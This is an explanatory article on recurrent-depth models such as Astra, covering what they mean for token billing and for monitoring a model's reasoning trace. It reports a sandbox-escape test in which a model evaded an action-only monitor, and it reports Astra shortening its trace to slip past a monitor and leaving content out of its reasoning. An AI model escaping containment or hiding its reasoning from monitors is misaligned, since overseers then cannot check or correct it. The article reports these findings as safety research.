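Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, gives the example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. In a written trace, the model might try 5 and 5, calculate that their product is 25, and then try 3 and 7. Each step takes several tokens, which the model can use in later steps. The trace gives the model more computation than a single pass through its layers and leaves a record of the failed attempt.

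With recurrent depth, a model passes its internal values through some or all of the same layers again before it picks a token. The model could in principle reject 5 and 5 during these extra passes, then write only "3 and 7".

| | One more written token | One more internal pass |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Goes through its layers and picks a token | Goes through the same layers again |
| What a reader of the full trace gets | Another piece of text | Nothing |
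| Effect on the billed token count | Adds one | None |
| Effect on the provider's cost | Raises it | Raises it |

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, sends every token through its 22 layers twice. This takes about as much computation as a model with 44 different layers, but the provider has to store only 22. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved the model too little to justify the extra computation.

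The number of passes can also vary. In a 2025 design called Mixture-of-Recursions, a small component inside the model decides how many passes each token gets. In another design, whoever runs the model can choose 8, 32 or 64 passes. All these models can still write a reasoning trace, because the passes add computation before each token without replacing the tokens.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within a day. He wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", released in 2023. Depth here means the number of sequential steps a model carries out before it writes a token. He called the reporting confused but, as Gizmodo noted, did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth.

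Raschka thought it highly likely that Astra used the technique, though OpenAI had not confirmed it when he wrote in September. He pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also fit an ordinary model with more layers. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), The Information had also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the trace readable. The post's guess is that Astra makes three or four passes.

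OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can complete far more tasks than earlier models when testers prevent it from writing any reasoning. Some of these tasks require an immediate number as the answer, so the model cannot write out intermediate steps. OpenAI had no plans to offer customers the mode without written reasoning.

OpenAI launched Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Its enterprise rate card applies the same rates at every reasoning level unless it states otherwise, and includes no separate charge for the amount of computation used per token. A higher effort level therefore costs the buyer more only if the model uses more tokens. Raschka concluded from OpenAI's benchmark charts that Astra did not use fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol across effort levels overall, but needed fewer to reach the same accuracy.

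### What extra passes do to the bill

The first section's formula for the metered margin assumed that every token costs the provider the same amount. If a provider charges *p* per output token, each pass costs *c* per token, and the model makes *n* passes for each of *T* tokens, the formula becomes

metered margin = (*p* − *n* × *c*) × *T*

Take Astra's output price of $50 per million and an invented cost of $10 per million tokens for each pass:

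| Output tokens | Passes per token | Buyer pays | Provider spends | Metered margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.12 |
| 3,000 | 2 | $0.15 | $0.06 | $0.09 |
| 2,000 | 2 | $0.10 | $0.04 | $0.06 |
| 1,000 | 2 | $0.05 | $0.02 | $0.03 |

At a fixed price, a second pass costs the provider three cents and earns nothing. If it shortens the trace, the provider also loses revenue. A provider seeking only to maximise metered charges would therefore prefer written reasoning to internal passes. Under a flat fee, the second pass saves the provider money if it cuts the token count by more than half, as in the last row.

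A provider could still profit from the second pass by raising its list price. In the last row, a price of $140 per million tokens would restore the 12-cent margin. That is almost three times the original list price, but the buyer would pay 14 cents per task instead of 15.

Fortune (2026) reported that the technique can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses were complaining about the cost of frontier models. Repeating layers can help a provider get the same quality from a smaller model, though it doesn't reduce the computation needed for each token. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study cited by Raschka, estimated that looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. These are ordinary engineering reasons to use recurrent depth, and there is no evidence that OpenAI chose it with billing in mind.

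A token count remains a fair measure of the work done if the number of passes is fixed, but a provider that can vary the number can profit from under-provision on metered plans too. Suppose a provider sells a model that makes two passes and uses 2,000 tokens, then reduces it to one pass without telling buyers. If the trace stays the same length, the buyer still pays 10 cents, and the provider's margin rises from six cents to eight. Even a perfect audit of the token count would not detect the change. If the weaker model wrote 3,000 tokens to make up for the lost pass, the buyer would pay 50% more and the margin would be 12 cents, double the original six.

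Charging for passes would remove the provider's reason to cut them, but the number of passes is even harder to check than a hidden token count. A buyer with the full trace can count its tokens but not the passes, because 3,000 tokens of text could have taken 3,000 passes or 12,000. Response time puts only a rough limit on the number of passes, as it does for hidden tokens. Audits that rely on the text or its usual length would not help, so the provider would have to run the model in an enclave or prove its computation cryptographically. If the model is open, a third party could rerun it on the text and calculate how many passes its rules required.

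### The objections and OpenAI's reply

Safety researchers were less worried about Astra's current depth than about what OpenAI or a competitor might do next. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote that OpenAI could massively increase the recurrence and destroy monitorability (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). His colleague Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true even if Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up.

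Pachocki gave a fuller reply in *An Alien Mind* (2026), which OpenAI published on 6 September. He agreed that the company's ability to rely on the trace was "progressively diminishing", but gave other causes:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
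- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, makes models more capable without any written reasoning.

He also said that OpenAI hid o1's trace mainly to protect it from training pressure and secondarily to prevent distillation. The 2024 announcement had given both reasons without ranking them.

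In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its trace, but this statement does not cover Astra's greater ability to work without a trace. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November by OpenAI researchers including Pachocki, found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written text. The researchers expected models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

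Doubling the depth may also more than double the length of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that this length doubles when the number of layers is multiplied by 1.3. At that rate, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The author was not very confident in the estimate, and expected repeated layers to help less than new ones.

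The dial objection remains open, although published research suggests that running more passes may not be worthwhile. One 3.5-billion-parameter model trained with an average of 32 passes, but a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026 uses only two. Nobody outside the large developers knows whether extra passes would be worthwhile in a model like Astra.

### The UK AI Security Institute's measurements

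On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It had warned in May that oversight was likely to erode without effective intervention. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical paper behind the report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

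The institute gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model had solved problems that would take about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, not of how long the models took.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a separate test on a wider set of tasks, also suggests that the jump was this large. It measured how long a task would take a human if Astra, working without a written reasoning trace, succeeds at it half the time. The estimate was probably 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra did so well that the researchers could not be precise. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models would reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

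The jump could have come from better pretraining, so these results do not show that recurrent depth caused it. Either way, a buyer can no longer take a low reasoning-token count to mean that the model did little reasoning.

The institute also tested how well a monitor works without the trace. It told models to try to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

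Ifeng reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Whether pressure for shorter reasoning makes it harder to read

Written reasoning can also become less useful to a reader without any change in architecture. Buyers want lower bills, and OpenAI advertises that it trained Astra to use fewer tokens. A lower token count is harmless if it comes from the model having fewer mistakes to correct. But the count also falls if the model drops the words that make a step understandable or does the step internally, and either change makes the reasoning harder to follow.

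The closest direct evidence is *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's 2025 finding that models are usually easier to monitor when they think for longer. The researchers ran models at different effort levels and had GPT-5 Thinking look for misbehaviour. They scored monitorability as

score = share of misbehaviour caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 80% of innocent cases therefore scores 0.72. A lower effort setting differs from a length penalty, in which training deducts reward for every extra token. A model trained with a length penalty might first learn to leave out padding, or it might learn a shorthand that people cannot follow. We cannot tell from the effort experiment which would happen.

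Raschka argues that Astra's traces may be shorter simply because the model is more capable. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and doubts that this makes Sol much less interpretable. This is a fair reason not to treat every short trace as a safety problem, but length does not seem to explain all of Astra's decline in monitorability. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card reports significantly lower monitorability for Astra than for Sol "across most output token lengths" when the monitor saw both the trace and the actions.

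Short traces seem to make evasion easier. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its trace, the model sometimes shortened the trace disproportionately, which occasionally let it escape detection. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no data on how often models do this without instructions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, so evasion may be limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

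*Full-bandwidth transformer*, an August 2026 paper that Raschka describes, links internal computation directly to trace length. The researchers fed a one-billion-parameter model's final internal state back in when it generated the next token. The model wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the difference disappeared after they trained it to follow instructions. They did not test whether the shorter traces were less faithful, or whether making the model larger would also have shortened them.

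A buyer billed by the token has little reason to pay for a more readable reasoning trace, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return only a summary. The provider needs the trace for monitoring, but under a flat fee it saves money when the trace is shorter. Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. TNW (2026) pointed out that people on both sides of the Astra dispute had signed that recommendation.
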